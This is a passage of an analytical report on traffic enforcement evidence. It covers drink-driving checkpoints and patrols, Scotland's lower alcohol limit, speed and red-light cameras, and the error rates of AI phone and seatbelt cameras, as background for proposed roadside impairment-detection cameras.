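The checkpoints also affected people who were not drunk. Traffic past the sites fell by 28 per cent, although only 2 or 3 per cent of drivers were drunk. Some drivers may have avoided the police for other reasons, such as having no licence, and others may have wanted to avoid delay or harassment. The researchers could not determine drivers' reasons, and they did not estimate the burden of the detours.

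### Patrols and publicity in Stockton

Extra police patrols are a closer precedent than checkpoints for a roadside camera that flags weaving cars, because patrols look for bad driving while checkpoints stop cars regardless of how they are being driven. The best-known patrol experiment ran in Stockton, California, from January 1976 to June 1979. Specially trained officers, usually ten at a time, looked for drunk drivers from 8 p.m. to 4 a.m. on Fridays and Saturdays. The city had no other major alcohol safety programme.

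Voas and Hause (1987), in *Deterring the Drinking Driver*, compared night-time crashes in Stockton with those in four other Californian cities and found that Stockton's fell by 10 to 15 per cent over the project. Daytime crashes did not fall in the same way, and neither did night-time crashes in the other cities. Crashes also fell on weeknights, when the special patrols were off duty. Drivers may have had a general impression that Stockton was strict, without knowing which nights the patrols worked.

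The evidence from Stockton, California, is more informative because the police stopped and restarted the patrols. *Increased D.U.I. Enforcement Program, Stockton, California* (Hause, Chavez and Hannon, 1979) reported that crashes fell significantly during 1976, when the patrols covered half of the city at a time. Crashes returned to their earlier level when the police withdrew the patrols for the first three months of 1977. The patrols then resumed for nine months across the whole city. Each officer made about 2.0 drink-driving arrests a shift, up from 1.3, but the fall in crashes was smaller and not statistically significant.

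Holder (1996), in *Using Computer Models to Predict Prevention Policy Outcomes*, attributes the pattern to publicity. According to Holder, the patrols made arrest nearly ten times as likely as usual, but crashes fell only after the news media drew attention to the risk. Crashes rose again when the coverage faded, even though the risk of arrest was still high, and had returned to their old level by the end of the programme. This may be consistent with the 10 to 15 per cent fall that Voas and Hause report, because that figure is an average over the whole project and could include a large early fall that later disappeared.

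The Stockton study covered one city and could not randomise who heard about the patrols. Still, a tenfold rise in the risk of arrest produced, at best, a modest fall in crashes. Other patrol programmes have had similar results. The College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, reports that total crashes fell with more drink-drive patrols in 13 of 20 studies, significantly in nine, but finds little effect on injuries or deaths. Many of these programmes also included publicity or checkpoints, so the patrols may not account for all of the reduction.

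### Changing the law without more testing

On 5 December 2014 Scotland lowered its legal limit from 0.08 to 0.05, while England and Wales kept theirs. The penalties stayed the same, and the police did not start random breath testing. In terms of Becker's inequality, a driver at 0.06 went from no penalty to the full penalty for drink-driving, but had roughly the same small chance of being breath-tested. Drivers over 0.08 faced the same penalty and the same chance of a test as before.

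Crashes did not detectably fall after Scotland lowered its drink-drive limit. *An evaluation of the effects of lowering blood alcohol concentration limits* (Haghpanahan, Lewsey and colleagues, 2019) analysed weekly crash rates from 2013 to 2016. Scotland's rate after the change was 1.01 times the rate before it, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.94 to 1.08. Compared with England and Wales, Scotland's rate rose by 7 per cent, but that rise is probably not real because it depends on calculating the rates from traffic counts. When the rates were calculated from population instead, the difference was 3 per cent and not significant, according to *A lower drink drive limit in Scotland*, a summary by NIHR, the UK's public funder of health research. Alcohol sales in pubs and restaurants fell by 0.7 per cent, so some people did respond a little.

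This study counted all crashes, so a small fall in drink-drive crashes could be hard to see. Francesconi and James (2021), in *None for the Road?*, used police records that show whether alcohol was involved. They compared Scottish local authorities with those in England and Wales, then with areas close to the border, and then with a weighted mix of English and Welsh areas whose earlier crash trends matched Scotland's. None of the three comparisons showed an effect on any type of crash, including drink-drive crashes.

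James and Francesconi blame weak enforcement and the lack of cheaper ways to get home. Police did not carry out more breath tests after the reform than before it, according to the University of Essex's *Introduction of strict drink drive limit has had no effect* (2021). In a later article, *Stricter drink-drive limits, enforcement and high-risk offenders*, they add that many drink-drive crashes involve people far above both limits, whom the new limit did not affect. If that is the main explanation, extra breath tests aimed at drivers between 0.05 and 0.08 would not have helped much either. Evidence from Scotland alone is not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

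Evidence from elsewhere is mixed on whether lower limits need extra testing to reduce deaths. Haghpanahan and colleagues cite a study in which the same change, in New South Wales in 1980 and Queensland in 1982, reduced fatal crashes by 8 and 18 per cent respectively before either state had random breath testing. They also cite a comparison of 15 European countries, in which a limit of 0.05 or less was associated with 7.4 per cent fewer deaths per distance driven. After the analysis allowed for random breath testing, the difference fell to 4.3 per cent and was no longer statistically significant.

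Scotland changed which drivers the law covered, while Benjamin Hansen's *Punishment and Deterrence* (2015) examines the effect of harsher penalties. It uses data on drivers tested by police in Washington State, where penalties increase at a BAC of 0.08 and again at 0.15. A driver who tests at 0.079 is much like one who tests at 0.081, so comparing drivers on either side of a threshold isolates the effect of the harsher penalty. Drivers just above each threshold were less likely to reoffend than drivers just below it.

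That is good evidence of specific deterrence, and it qualifies Ross's finding that severe penalties alone do little to deter drink-driving. But it covers only people whom police had already caught, so it does not show whether heavier penalties deter everyone else. It also implies that being stopped and tested deters a driver less than being convicted does. If so, stopping a flagged driver at 0.04 and sending him home may not change his habits much.

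### From checkpoints to cameras

About 800 vehicles passed the average Rajasthan checkpoint in an evening. Police stopped about 105 of them and caught fewer than two drunk drivers. This was an inefficient way to catch drunk drivers, but all 800 drivers saw the police. If a camera had picked out 20 cars and police had caught as many drunk drivers, far fewer sober people would have lost time. But about 780 drivers would have gone home without knowing that police were looking for drunk drivers, because stopping sober people is part of what makes a checkpoint visible.

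Testing every driver may not be necessary for this effect. In the 2001 American review, selective testing, in which police breath-test only drivers they suspect of drinking, did as well as random testing. Drivers who speak to an officer and drive on untested still learn that the police are out. With cameras, police could get some of the same effect by stopping flagged cars on busy roads, where other drivers can see.

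Secret cameras have an advantage too, because drivers cannot avoid a camera they do not know about, but a camera at a fixed site would probably not stay secret for long. Moving the cameras would copy the rotating checkpoints, and a trailer is easier to move than a team of officers. But the Rajasthan drivers seem to have learned about checkpoints mostly from their own encounters, since a version of the model in which everyone immediately heard about every checkpoint fitted the arrest data much worse. Banerjee and colleagues note that those drivers did not have the navigation app Waze, which lets drivers warn each other about police. Where such apps are common, a moving camera may be unpredictable for only part of an evening.

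Police could also announce that cameras are in use without saying where. In a simulation by Banerjee and colleagues, announcing a campaign of 20 checkpoints in advance increased the predicted fall in drunk driving from 36 to 46 per cent. The prediction applies to drivers with no experience of enforcement, and Stockton suggests that publicity stops working when news coverage ends.

In-car systems raise a different displacement problem, because drivers can avoid them by using an older car but not by taking another road.

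The field studies also help show how much a camera site would add to the existing risk of arrest. Bergen and colleagues estimate that Americans drove while impaired about 80 times for every arrest in 2010, or a risk of about 1.25 per cent a trip. That is much higher than the 1970s estimates that Ross collected, but it relies on drivers' own reports, which probably miss many trips, so the real risk may be lower. The imaginary camera site in the previous section gives each drunken trip a 0.3 per cent chance of ending in a failed breath test. If the 1.25 per cent estimate is right, the site would raise the risk by about a quarter, a far smaller proportional increase than in Stockton.

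Even that gain depends on officers turning up at the site. Rajasthan's police held only about 63 per cent of the checkpoints the researchers scheduled. Teams from a reserve force were 44 per cent more likely than local officers to hold theirs. The reserve teams' vehicles carried GPS trackers, and their members hoped that good attendance would earn them a transfer.

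## What speed and red-light cameras show about automated enforcement

Police in Rajasthan failed to hold more than a third of their scheduled checkpoints. Speed and red-light cameras largely avoid this problem because no one has to stop the car. The device detects the offence and photographs the number plate, someone usually checks the image, and the vehicle's owner gets a penalty in the post. Toronto's speed cameras produced 94,243 tickets in their first month at 150 sites, according to the City of Toronto's *Feasibility of Limiting the Number of Automated Speed Enforcement Infractions* (2025). That is about 20 a day from each camera, whereas a team of officers at a Rajasthan checkpoint caught fewer than two drunk drivers an evening.

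Speed and red-light cameras come close to the experiment Ross wanted for drink-driving, in which the authorities raise the real chance of punishment and keep it high for years.

### Speed cameras and crashes

The standard summary is the 2010 Cochrane review *Do speed cameras reduce road traffic crashes, injuries and deaths?* by Wilson and colleagues, which covers 35 studies. All 28 studies that measured crashes found fewer after cameras were installed. Near the cameras, total crashes fell by 8 to 49 per cent, with most falls between 14 and 25 per cent, and crashes that killed or seriously injured someone fell by 11 to 44 per cent.

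Wilson and colleagues rated the studies as moderate quality at best and did not calculate an average effect because the studies differed too much. They were confident that cameras reduce crashes, but not about the size of the reduction. None of the studies came from a low-income country. In the longer studies the benefit held steady or grew, whereas the effect of the drink-driving laws that Ross reviewed faded within months or a few years.

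Regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually high count to be followed by a more ordinary one, can make cameras look more effective than they are. Authorities usually put cameras where there have recently been many crashes, and some of those places have only had bad luck. Suppose a city has 100 equally dangerous junctions, each with an average of four crashes a year. In any one year, chance alone will give about five of them eight crashes or more, and those five will average nearly nine. If the city puts cameras there, crashes at those junctions will probably fall by more than half the next year, even if the cameras have no effect.

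A comparison group does not solve this if its sites had an ordinary year, because they have no run of bad luck to recover from. Road safety researchers often correct for it by estimating how many crashes a site should expect without a camera:

expected crashes = w × (average for similar sites) + (1 − w) × (the site's own count)

The weight w is between 0 and 1, and it is larger when the site's own record is short or similar sites differ little from one another. Suppose similar sites average four crashes, the chosen site had nine before the camera, and w is 0.6. The expected number without the camera is then six. If the site has five crashes with the camera, the estimated reduction is 17 per cent, while a simple before-and-after comparison would give 44 per cent.

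*Do speed cameras reduce road traffic collisions?* (2019) estimated that cameras in England reduced crashes at their sites by about 15 per cent, near the bottom of the range in which most of the Cochrane results fall. The study modelled both how authorities choose camera sites and what determines the number of crashes, using a method that gives a sound estimate even if only one of the models is right.

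Any trial of roadside impairment cameras will face the same problem, because police will want to put them where drunk drivers have recently crashed. The simplest remedy is to list such places and choose at random which ones get a camera.

### How far the effect reaches

*Voronoi-Based Heuristic Algorithms for Speed Camera Location Considering Area-Wide Influence* cites estimates of a speed camera's reach that range from a few hundred metres to several kilometres. Some studies in the Cochrane review looked at whole areas rather than camera sites and found falls of 9 to 35 per cent in all crashes.

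The effect can also end when the camera is removed. Researchers at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children and Toronto Metropolitan University studied mobile cameras in 250 school zones between July 2020 and December 2022. The hospital reported in *Automated speed enforcement significantly reduces speeding in Toronto school zones* that the share of vehicles speeding fell by 45 per cent while a camera was present. The 85th percentile speed, which 85 per cent of vehicles do not exceed, fell by 10.7 km/h. After the cameras were moved, speeding returned to its earlier level.

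Speeds rose again after the cameras left, which makes it more believable that the cameras had reduced them. If the cameras had simply arrived during a period of unusually high speeds, speeds should have stayed down after they left. The pandemic disrupted traffic during the study, but its effects are unlikely to have coincided with each camera's arrival and removal. The researchers did not measure injuries.

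The share of drivers who obey the speed limit near a permanent camera may keep rising over time. At six of Ottawa's first camera sites, it rose from 16 per cent before the cameras to 87 per cent after four years, according to a city staff report covered by Global News.

A camera's short reach matters less for speeding than it would for drink-driving. A speeding driver can obey the law by braking for 300 metres, which is most of what a city wants from a camera outside a school. A drunk driver can't sober up on approaching a camera, so the way to avoid it is to stay off the road or, as many in Rajasthan seem to have done, take another route.

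### Ontario switches its cameras off

Ontario's government ended cities' power to run speed cameras on 14 November 2025, months after the Toronto study. Staff then measured speeds at 104 former camera sites for the City of Toronto's *Supplemental Report on the Safety Impacts of the Cancellation* (2026). The 85th percentile speed had risen by an average of 4.8 km/h. The share of vehicles over the limit had risen from about 20 to 44 per cent, and the share at least 11 km/h over from 2.0 to 8.1 per cent. Staff checked that their temporary equipment agreed with the old cameras to within 1 km/h.

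The fastest group, drivers at least 16 km/h over the limit, grew from 0.6 to 2.9 per cent of vehicles. News reports led with the relative increase of nearly 400 per cent.

Deaths are harder to interpret. Toronto had 25 fatal collisions between December 2025 and May 2026. CP24's *Drivers speeding well above posted limit has surged nearly 400 per cent* (2026) compared this with lower numbers in the three previous winters and springs, when the cameras were running. The staff report also includes the winter and spring before those, when there were 25 fatal collisions with cameras in use. Only two of the latest 25 happened within 100 metres of a former camera site. The staff concluded that they needed more time to judge the effect on deaths.

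Doug Ford, Ontario's premier, called the cameras a "cash grab" and said that speed bumps work better. Some opponents repeatedly vandalised the cameras, as CTV News' *More speed cameras cut down, vandalized in Toronto* describes. City staff said the fines were meant to deter speeding, not to raise money. But the camera programme had funded C$31.2 million of school crossing guards and C$3.9 million of traffic police, so the city stood to lose money if drivers obeyed the limit. After the ban, the mayor, Olivia Chow, complained that the money for the guards had gone.

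The speed cameras were withdrawn despite good evidence that they slowed drivers. Impairment cameras that only alert police would be less open to the accusation that they exist to raise money, because a flag carries no fine. But they would also depend on public consent, which they could quickly lose by flagging sober drivers.

### Red-light cameras and a different kind of crash

A red-light camera photographs vehicles that enter a junction after the signal has turned red. It is meant to prevent right-angle crashes, in which one car hits the side of another crossing its path. But a driver who fears a fine may brake hard at an amber light and be hit by the car behind.

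*Red light camera interventions for reducing traffic violations and traffic crashes* (Cohn, Kakar and colleagues, 2020) pooled the results of 38 studies, most of them from the United States or Australia. Right-angle crashes fell by 24 per cent and crashes with injuries by 20 per cent, but rear-end crashes rose by 19 per cent. The effect on the total number of crashes was unclear.

Studies that allowed for regression to the mean tended to report smaller falls in right-angle crashes with injuries, and in studies that controlled better for other differences, the fall in right-angle crashes was not statistically significant. Cohn and colleagues rated only five of the 38 studies as having a low risk of bias. An earlier review by Erke was less favourable, finding that right-angle crashes fell by about 10 per cent and rear-end crashes rose by 40 per cent. However, *Effects of interventions for preventing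 road traffic crashes*, an overview of such reviews, rates the quality of Erke's review as critically low.

Gallagher and Fisher (2020), in *Criminal Deterrence When There Are Offsetting Risks*, studied Houston, Texas, where voters ended the city's red-light camera programme in a 2010 referendum. The vote covered every camera, which made the test cleaner because nobody had picked out particular junctions after a recent run of crashes. Using 12 years of police crash records, they found that angle crashes rose by roughly a quarter without the cameras, while all other crashes fell by nearly a fifth. They found no evidence that the cameras had reduced the total number of crashes or injuries.

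The pooled 20 per cent fall in injury crashes is based on many cities, while the Houston result comes from only one. But most of the pooled studies are weak, so it is doubtful that red-light cameras prevent as many injuries as that figure implies. It is clearer that drivers change the specific behaviour a camera punishes, and that this change can create a new danger.

Impairment detection could also move crashes elsewhere or cause new ones. A drinking driver might avoid a camera by taking a narrow, unlit road, and a car that stops itself in a traffic lane could cause a rear-end crash, as red-light cameras can. An evaluation that counted only alcohol-related crashes at camera sites would miss crashes on the other road, and would miss the rear-end crash if the driver of the stopped car was sober. Researchers would have to count all crashes across a wider area.

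### What a ticket does to the person who gets it

Most of these studies measure traffic as a whole, which mixes general and specific deterrence. Dušek and Traxler (2022), in *Learning from Law Enforcement*, isolated the effect on the people punished. They used Czech speed-camera records covering more than a million cars over several years. They compared cars just above the speed that triggered a ticket with cars just below it, as Hansen did with breath-test thresholds. They also tracked how the same cars behaved before and after a ticket.

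Dušek and Traxler found that after a ticket, the rate of speeding fell by a third and the rate of reoffending by 70 per cent. The effect was immediate and lasted at least two years. Larger fines seemed to add a little, but the estimate was imprecise. Dušek and Traxler concluded that a ticket changes behaviour mainly because drivers learn from it that speed limits are enforced, which fits Nagin's view that the chance of getting caught matters more than the size of the penalty.

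The records come from the cameras, so they show only how people drive past cameras. Drivers also learn an unusually clear lesson from a speeding ticket, because they can expect another if they speed past a working camera again. A drunk driver would get past the hypothetical camera site described earlier seven times in ten, so being caught there once would be a weaker lesson.

Tickets by post also arrive late. Toronto's councillors asked in 2025 whether the city could limit how many tickets an owner received from one camera before the first letter came. Staff found that repeat offenders had received about 5,800 of the first month's tickets, or 6 per cent. They advised against a limit, partly because deterrence "relies on timely consequence". They gave no measurement to support this, and it is a better argument for faster letters, since a ticket cannot deter an owner who does not yet know about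 it. A roadside flag followed by a breath test would be much faster, because the driver would know the result within minutes.

### Wrong fines and how the authorities corrected them

In January 2014 the *Baltimore Sun* revealed an audit of Baltimore's speed cameras that the city had not made public. A consultant had examined the system's performance in 2012 and estimated that more than 10 per cent of tickets were wrong, far above the rate that officials had claimed. The city was issuing roughly 700,000 tickets a year at $40 each, so a 10 per cent error rate would mean 70,000 wrong tickets and $2.8 million in fines. The newspaper had earlier found a speeding ticket for a car that the camera's video showed stopped at a red light. Baltimore shut the network down in 2013 and did not bring speed cameras back until 2017.

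England's recent error was much rarer, but it took years to find. Some English motorways and main roads have variable speed limits, which change with traffic and are shown on overhead signs. After an upgrade that began in 2019, the cameras sometimes updated slightly later than the signs, so a camera could record a driver as speeding when the limit had already changed. National Highways, the state-owned company that runs these roads, disclosed the fault in *Fix being rolled out after variable speed camera anomaly* (15 December 2025). It had found about 2,650 false activations since 2021, out of more than 6 million.

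About 0.04 per cent of activations, or one in 2,300, were wrong, and not every activation led to a penalty. The false positive rate, which is the share of law-abiding drivers whom the cameras caught, must have been even lower, because most cars that passed the cameras never set them off.

National Highways first learned of a problem in January 2025. It told the Department for Transport only in September, after someone challenged a speeding charge on the M5 motorway, according to the roads minister's statement to Parliament (Lightwood, *Speed enforcement on the Strategic Road Network*). By mid-October National Highways knew the fault was national, and it stopped its supplier from sending the data to police. Independent reviewers later found ten missed opportunities to deal with the problem before the public announcement. They blamed unheard warnings, wrong assumptions about the cause and slow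 leadership (reported in Ames, 2026, *Cover-up, spin and defensiveness do not breed confidence*).

The correction affected far more people than the fault had. The government promised to refund fines, remove penalty points and reverse wrong prosecutions. A minister told the House of Lords that drivers with evidence of other costs, such as those from losing a licence, could take it to National Highways (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Police chiefs also told the forces involved to cancel cases in progress whether or not the fault had affected them, although most of those drivers had probably been speeding. This ended thousands of fines and prosecutions, and tens of thousands of the speed awareness courses that drivers can take instead of a penalty.

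In November 2026 the government disclosed another possible fault from the same upgrade. The Home Office then revoked the cameras' type approval, the official certificate that a device model is reliable enough for enforcement. This took 154 cameras out of use, according to Auto Express' *154 speed cameras deactivated after drivers are wrongly fined*. In Ireland, faults in two fixed cameras invalidated more than 2,700 speeding offences, as Cunningham (2026) reported in *C&AG* from the state auditor's findings that September.

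None of these drivers had a second measurement equivalent to a roadside breath test. In England, such a check might have exposed on the first night an error that lasted at least four years.

### Speed is a measurement, impairment is an inference

Technicians can check whether a speed camera is accurate by using it to measure a vehicle travelling at a known speed. They can't check a camera that scores weaving this way, because no known amount of weaving corresponds to a BAC of 0.08.

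This affects whether authorities can correct mistakes later. In the English case, the cameras seem to have measured speed correctly, but the readings were matched to the wrong limit on the sign. National Highways could therefore check four years of records and count the false activations. If police had punished drivers for weaving based on a score, nobody could later establish how much each driver had drunk.

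Drivers can check their speedometer to see whether they are speeding and slow down within seconds. Someone who has had three glasses of wine has only a rough idea of their BAC and doesn't know how a camera will score their driving. People can therefore learn exactly how to respond to a speed camera, but an impairment camera gives them only a vague warning.

A speed camera's photograph and radar reading are also as reliable a month later as on the day they were taken, so a city can fine the driver by mail. But alcohol leaves the blood within hours, so police have to reach a flagged driver the same night.

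## What phone and seatbelt cameras show about AI enforcement

Cameras that catch drivers holding phones or not wearing seatbelts fall somewhere between speed cameras and impairment detection, since software estimates the offence from a photograph and no instrument measures it. The software judges, for example, whether an object in a driver's hand is a phone, and a person usually checks the result before anyone is fined. New South Wales has fined drivers this way since March 2020, and other Australian states have followed. Their records show how often reviewers overrule the software and how drivers respond to the cameras.

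### From photograph to fine

*Mobile phone and seatbelt detection trial* (2023), by New Zealand's transport agency, Waka Kotahi, describes the first steps in detecting an offence during a six-month trial in Auckland. A camera photographs the front of each approaching vehicle, focusing on the driver's hands. A roadside computer scans the picture for a phone or a missing seatbelt, and if it finds neither, the camera deletes the picture immediately. Otherwise the system encrypts the picture and sends it to the supplier's office. Staff there see cropped pictures in random order, without location or identifying details, and click "yes" or "no" for each.

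The later steps vary. In Queensland, two officials at the state revenue office look at every picture the supplier's staff pass on before deciding whether to issue a fine. In South Australia, a police adjudication officer checks the images again, according to Think Road Safety's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The notice goes to the vehicle's registered owner, who can ask for a review, name another driver or go to court. In Devon and Cornwall, where police have used the cameras for three years, at least two people review each picture. The driver then gets a warning letter or a notice of intended prosecution, depending on the seriousness of the offence, according to Road Safety GB's *AI cameras have positive effect on road safety in Devon & Cornwall* (2025).

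### How many selections people reject

Queensland Audit Office's *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (2025) gives counts for each stage of that state's programme in 2024.

| Stage | Number | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Assessments by the software | 208.4 million | |
| Assessments checked by the supplier's staff | 2.7 million | 1.3% |
| Potential offences checked by the revenue office | 137,000 | 5% |
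| Fines issued | 114,000 | 83% |

The supplier's staff therefore rejected about 95 per cent of what the software selected, and the revenue office rejected about a sixth of the rest. Roughly 1 selection in 24 led to a fine. These shares are approximate because the software may assess the same picture once for phones and again for seatbelts, and because the fines include some that the state later withdrew.

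The software's job was to discard pictures that were unlikely to show an offence, and it discarded 98.7 per cent of them, so a 95 per cent rejection rate doesn't mean it failed. The operator can choose how confident the software must be before it passes a picture on. According to the audit, the large number of checks lets staff examine more of the software's results while its accuracy improves. A low threshold takes a little of a reviewer's time, and innocent drivers never learn that anyone looked at their pictures.

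Human reviewers in New South Wales seem to reject a far smaller share of detections. The software flagged 85,328 potential seatbelt offences in the first year of enforcement, and the state issued 72,104 fines, so reviewers rejected about 15 per cent, according to *AI Enforcement Cameras Lead to Over $100 Million in Fines*. Queensland's revenue office rejected a similar share, so the New South Wales count may begin after a first round of checks that removed the obvious mistakes. New South Wales has not released equivalent figures for phones.

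The state's transport agency has nevertheless proposed letting the software issue fines without human review. WhichCar reported in 2026 that the proposal had not yet gone to the government. Critics compare it to Robodebt, an automated federal welfare-debt scheme that a court later ruled unlawful. If reviewers were right about the pictures they rejected, a fully automatic system would have issued about 13,000 wrong seatbelt fines in that first year.

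### Nearly 19,000 potential offences

A recent British trial shows how easy it is to misread raw counts from these cameras. *Two weeks, 19,000 road offences* (Musa, 2026) reported that camera trailers stood outside fire stations in Birmingham and Wolverhampton from 19 to 31 March 2026. Initial scans flagged 17,225 potential seatbelt offences and 1,920 potential phone offences. The West Midlands Combined Authority published the results in October in *“Belt up and switch off” Mayor issues urgent warning*, which described the pictures as showing "motorists risking lives".

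The authority had people check a sample of 8,024 images, but it did not announce the result of that check or the number of vehicles that passed. If reviewers rejected the same share of selections as the supplier's staff did in Queensland, fewer than 1,000 of the 19,145 would remain, compared with more than 16,000 at the New South Wales rate. The trial involved no enforcement, so drivers had no chance to dispute their pictures.

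Police in the West Midlands penalise about 2,000 drivers a year for using a phone, but two camera trailers flagged nearly that many in 13 days. Even if only a quarter of those flags were correct, ordinary policing must miss almost all phone use at the wheel.

The New Zealand trial's figures also conflict. Waka Kotahi reported that 1 in 42 drivers were using a phone, but it detected only 242,959 phone and seatbelt offences combined among 12.8 million vehicles, or about 1 in 53.

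### What the software misses

Deleting unflagged pictures protects drivers' privacy, but auditors can then count the offences the software missed only if they take a sample before the deletion. Waka Kotahi's outside audit would normally have covered 1,200 images, but a configuration fault reduced it to 487. The software found 14 offending drivers in them and the auditor found 17, so the agency concluded that the system detects over 82 per cent of offences. With only 17 offenders in the sample, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 57 to 96 per cent. An earlier system that Queensland tried in 2019 detected only 35.1 per cent of phone offences, and the supplier attributes the difference to better technology since.

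An impairment camera would be harder to audit than a phone camera. An auditor can see a phone in a photograph the software did not flag, but to find drinking drivers a camera had missed, police would have to breath-test a random sample of unflagged drivers.

### Falling detections

Detections have dropped steeply in several places. In New South Wales, cameras detected 1 in 82 drivers using a phone illegally during a pilot in early 2019. By 2022 the state was fining 1 in 585, according to Transport for NSW's *NSW Automated Enforcement Camera Programs* (2024). The first figure is for detections and the second is for penalty notices, so the real fall may be smaller than it looks.

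South Australia's cameras were detecting about 1,300 drivers a day when they started in June 2024. Over the next three months police sent only letters, and the number fell to about 350 a day. After six months of fines, detections had fallen 86 per cent in total, according to the South Australian Government's *Mobile phone use by drivers down with new cameras*. Most of the fall therefore came before police issued any fines. Nagin would expect this, although drivers also knew that fines were coming. However, in South Australia Police's *Mobile phone detection camera fines six month update*, a superintendent called the number of repeat offenders "disappointing".

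Cornish Stuff's *AI Road Safety Cameras Reduce Offences in Devon and Cornwall* (2025) reported that average daily detections on the A38 at Landrake in Cornwall fell from 83 to 14 for seatbelt offences and from 50 to 10 for phone offences between 2023 and 2025. The head of road safety for the local police called this a "prolonged and significant reduction".

It probably is one at that spot. But people who drive through Landrake every day may have learned where the trailer stands, and they can put the phone down for just those few hundred metres. A few may take another road. Daily detections also depend on how many vehicles pass and on any changes to the software, so a rate per vehicle, like the one in New South Wales, is better evidence. None of these figures comes with a comparison to similar roads without cameras.

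Casualty records don't establish what effect phone and seatbelt cameras have. In Devon and Cornwall, the number of people killed or seriously injured on the roads fell from 790 in 2022 to 678 in 2024. In the Australian state of Victoria, road deaths have risen since the cameras began work in 2023, according to the Victorian Auditor-General's Office's *Reducing the Harm Caused by Distracted Drivers*. Victoria does not count deaths caused by phones or missing seatbelts separately. Speed, alcohol, the amount of traffic and many other factors affect both totals. Isolating the cameras' effect would take a randomised trial that also measured phone use on roads where drivers do not expect a camera.

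The number of fines is an even worse guide to behaviour. Seatbelt fines in New South Wales rose by 2,357 per cent to 132,755 in 2024–25, the first year of seatbelt cameras, according to a report by the motoring organisation NRMA, which is the subject of Xinhua's *Seatbelt fines issued in Australian state surge by over 2,000 pct* (2026). That implies about 5,400 fines the year before. Drivers had not suddenly stopped wearing seatbelts, and cameras had detected 126,728 of the new offences. (This is far more than the 72,104 fines in the other count for the cameras' first year, so the two must cover different periods or different sets of fines.)

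Wearing a belt incorrectly, rather than not wearing one, accounted for 88 per cent of the camera fines. In the NRMA's survey, 16 per cent of people said they do not always wear their seatbelt correctly, and 40 per cent wrongly believed that the driver and the passenger would both be fined if the passenger's belt was wrong, when in fact the driver pays. A fine can't deter people who don't know they are breaking the rule, or who think somebody else will share the cost.

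### Hidden and signposted cameras

No programme seems to have directly compared hidden phone cameras with signposted ones, but New South Wales has used both hidden and signposted speed cameras. Its permanent speed cameras are at known dangerous places. Three years after installation, a typical one issues 78 per cent fewer fines than in its first month, and in 2022 more than 99 per cent of vehicles passing these cameras kept to the limit.

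The state's mobile speed cameras move among 1,166 locations on a random schedule, and for part of 2021 and 2022 they operated without warning signs. In speed surveys, the share of cars speeding reached its lowest level on record in 2021 or 2022 in six of the nine speed zones. Between those years, the share fell from 23 to 14 per cent in 80 km/h zones but rose from 30 to 41 per cent in 100 km/h zones. The pandemic was also still affecting traffic. The surveys are suggestive evidence that unpredictable cameras reduce speeding more widely than permanent ones, but they do not show how much of the change was due to the missing signs.

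Transport for NSW tells drivers that its phone cameras operate "anywhere, anytime". This is much like the announced campaign at undisclosed sites that Banerjee and colleagues simulated for drink-driving. Keeping the sites secret matters more for drink-driving, because a driver who sees a warning sign can put down a phone but cannot quickly sober up.

Hidden cameras work badly when penalty letters are slow to arrive. Bunch reported in *AI-camera traffic fines withdrawn after drivers appeal* that some drivers in Western Australia received several fines for the same offence on the same day. The state waived some of the fines.

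### Errors and who found them

In spring 2026, Greek media published leaked data on a pilot of AI cameras around Athens. The cameras had generated about 13,000 citations in two months. Police officers had reviewed 5,500 of them and upheld only 400, according to Carscoops' *AI Cameras Fined Empty Seats For Not Wearing Seatbelts* (2026). Officers dropped 3,800 speeding citations because Greek law does not yet provide for fines based on average speed. The other 1,300 rejections, mostly for phones and seatbelts, reflect badly on the software, which had mistaken vapes and gear changes for phone use, missed seatbelts against dark shirts and reported unbelted passengers in empty seats.

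According to the Greek government's own figures, it had confirmed 2,453 citations over about the same period and accepted only 52 of the 420 objections from drivers. The gap between 2,453 and 400 is a reason to be cautious about the leaked data.

Human reviewers can make the same mistake as the software. Dutch officers check pictures from phone-detection cameras before a fine goes out, but one driver, Tim Hansen, was still fined for using a phone when he was scratching his head. He found the error only because he could look up the photograph.

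Western Australia's count of wrongly issued seatbelt fines depends on drivers appealing. In the first six months of seatbelt fines, the state issued more than 53,000, and drivers appealed against 3,381. About 60 per cent of the appeals succeeded. The police minister pointed out that the state had withdrawn less than 4 per cent of all the fines, and said that the "vast majority" were accurate. But that percentage counts only errors that drivers contested. Drivers with good grounds are more likely to appeal, so the true error rate is probably much closer to 4 per cent than to 60, but the appeals alone can't establish it. WhichCar has more recently reported that about 7 per cent of more than 81,000 fines were overturned.

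In some of these cases the photograph was accurate. Police dropped hundreds of prosecutions because they could not prove that the driver knew a passenger's belt was not properly worn. Julie Freeman, an opposition politician, argued in *AI Camera Fines Dropped* (2026) that drivers who had paid without contesting their fines were now "watching others having identical fines withdrawn". She has a partisan interest in attacking the programme, but the complaint is fair, because drivers who pay promptly do not benefit when someone else's appeal exposes a weakness.

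Queensland's best-known error happened after the review stage. Between November 2021 and August 2023, the system wrongly gave some drivers double demerit points for repeat offences involving a passenger's seatbelt. *Camera glitch leaves drivers incorrectly suspended* (Barton) reports that the fault affected 1,842 drivers and that 626 wrongly had their licences suspended. The minister said that the offences had all been correctly recorded (Queensland Government, 2023).

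Reviewers could not have caught this, because each judged a single picture and the fault lay in how the system added up points. According to GovTech Review's *Fault uncovered in camera detection program*, the transport department found the fault after 22 months by analysing the offences it had issued. When the minister reported to parliament, 121 people still had suspended licences (Queensland Parliament, 2023). Two years later, the Auditor-General told a committee that the department had still not completed a full ethical risk assessment of the cameras (Queensland Parliament, *Public Briefing*, 2025).

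### Where the human check has to happen

A reviewer can see a phone in a photograph but not a driver's blood alcohol concentration. A clip of a weaving car may not show whether the driver is drunk, tired or distracted. Police have begun trying the same cameras on impaired drivers, but a roadside breath test has to decide those cases.

This makes each wrong selection a much greater burden on police and drivers. Queensland's supplier checked about 7,400 selections a day and rejected about 19 in 20. If the checks had been roadside stops, police would have pulled over about 19 innocent drivers for each one sent on to the next stage. No police force has the officers to do that, and few drivers would accept it. An impairment camera therefore needs a much higher threshold than a phone camera, but raising the threshold lets more drinking drivers through.

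Warning letters would not work as well for impairment detection either. A South Australian who received one for using a phone knew whether he had been holding it. A sober driver who received one for weaving would learn only that the camera had made a mistake, and a drunk driver could claim the same.

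## How accurately machines detect drinking drivers

Software that detects drinking has to rely on changes in how people look and drive. These changes are often small and vary from person to person.

### The signs

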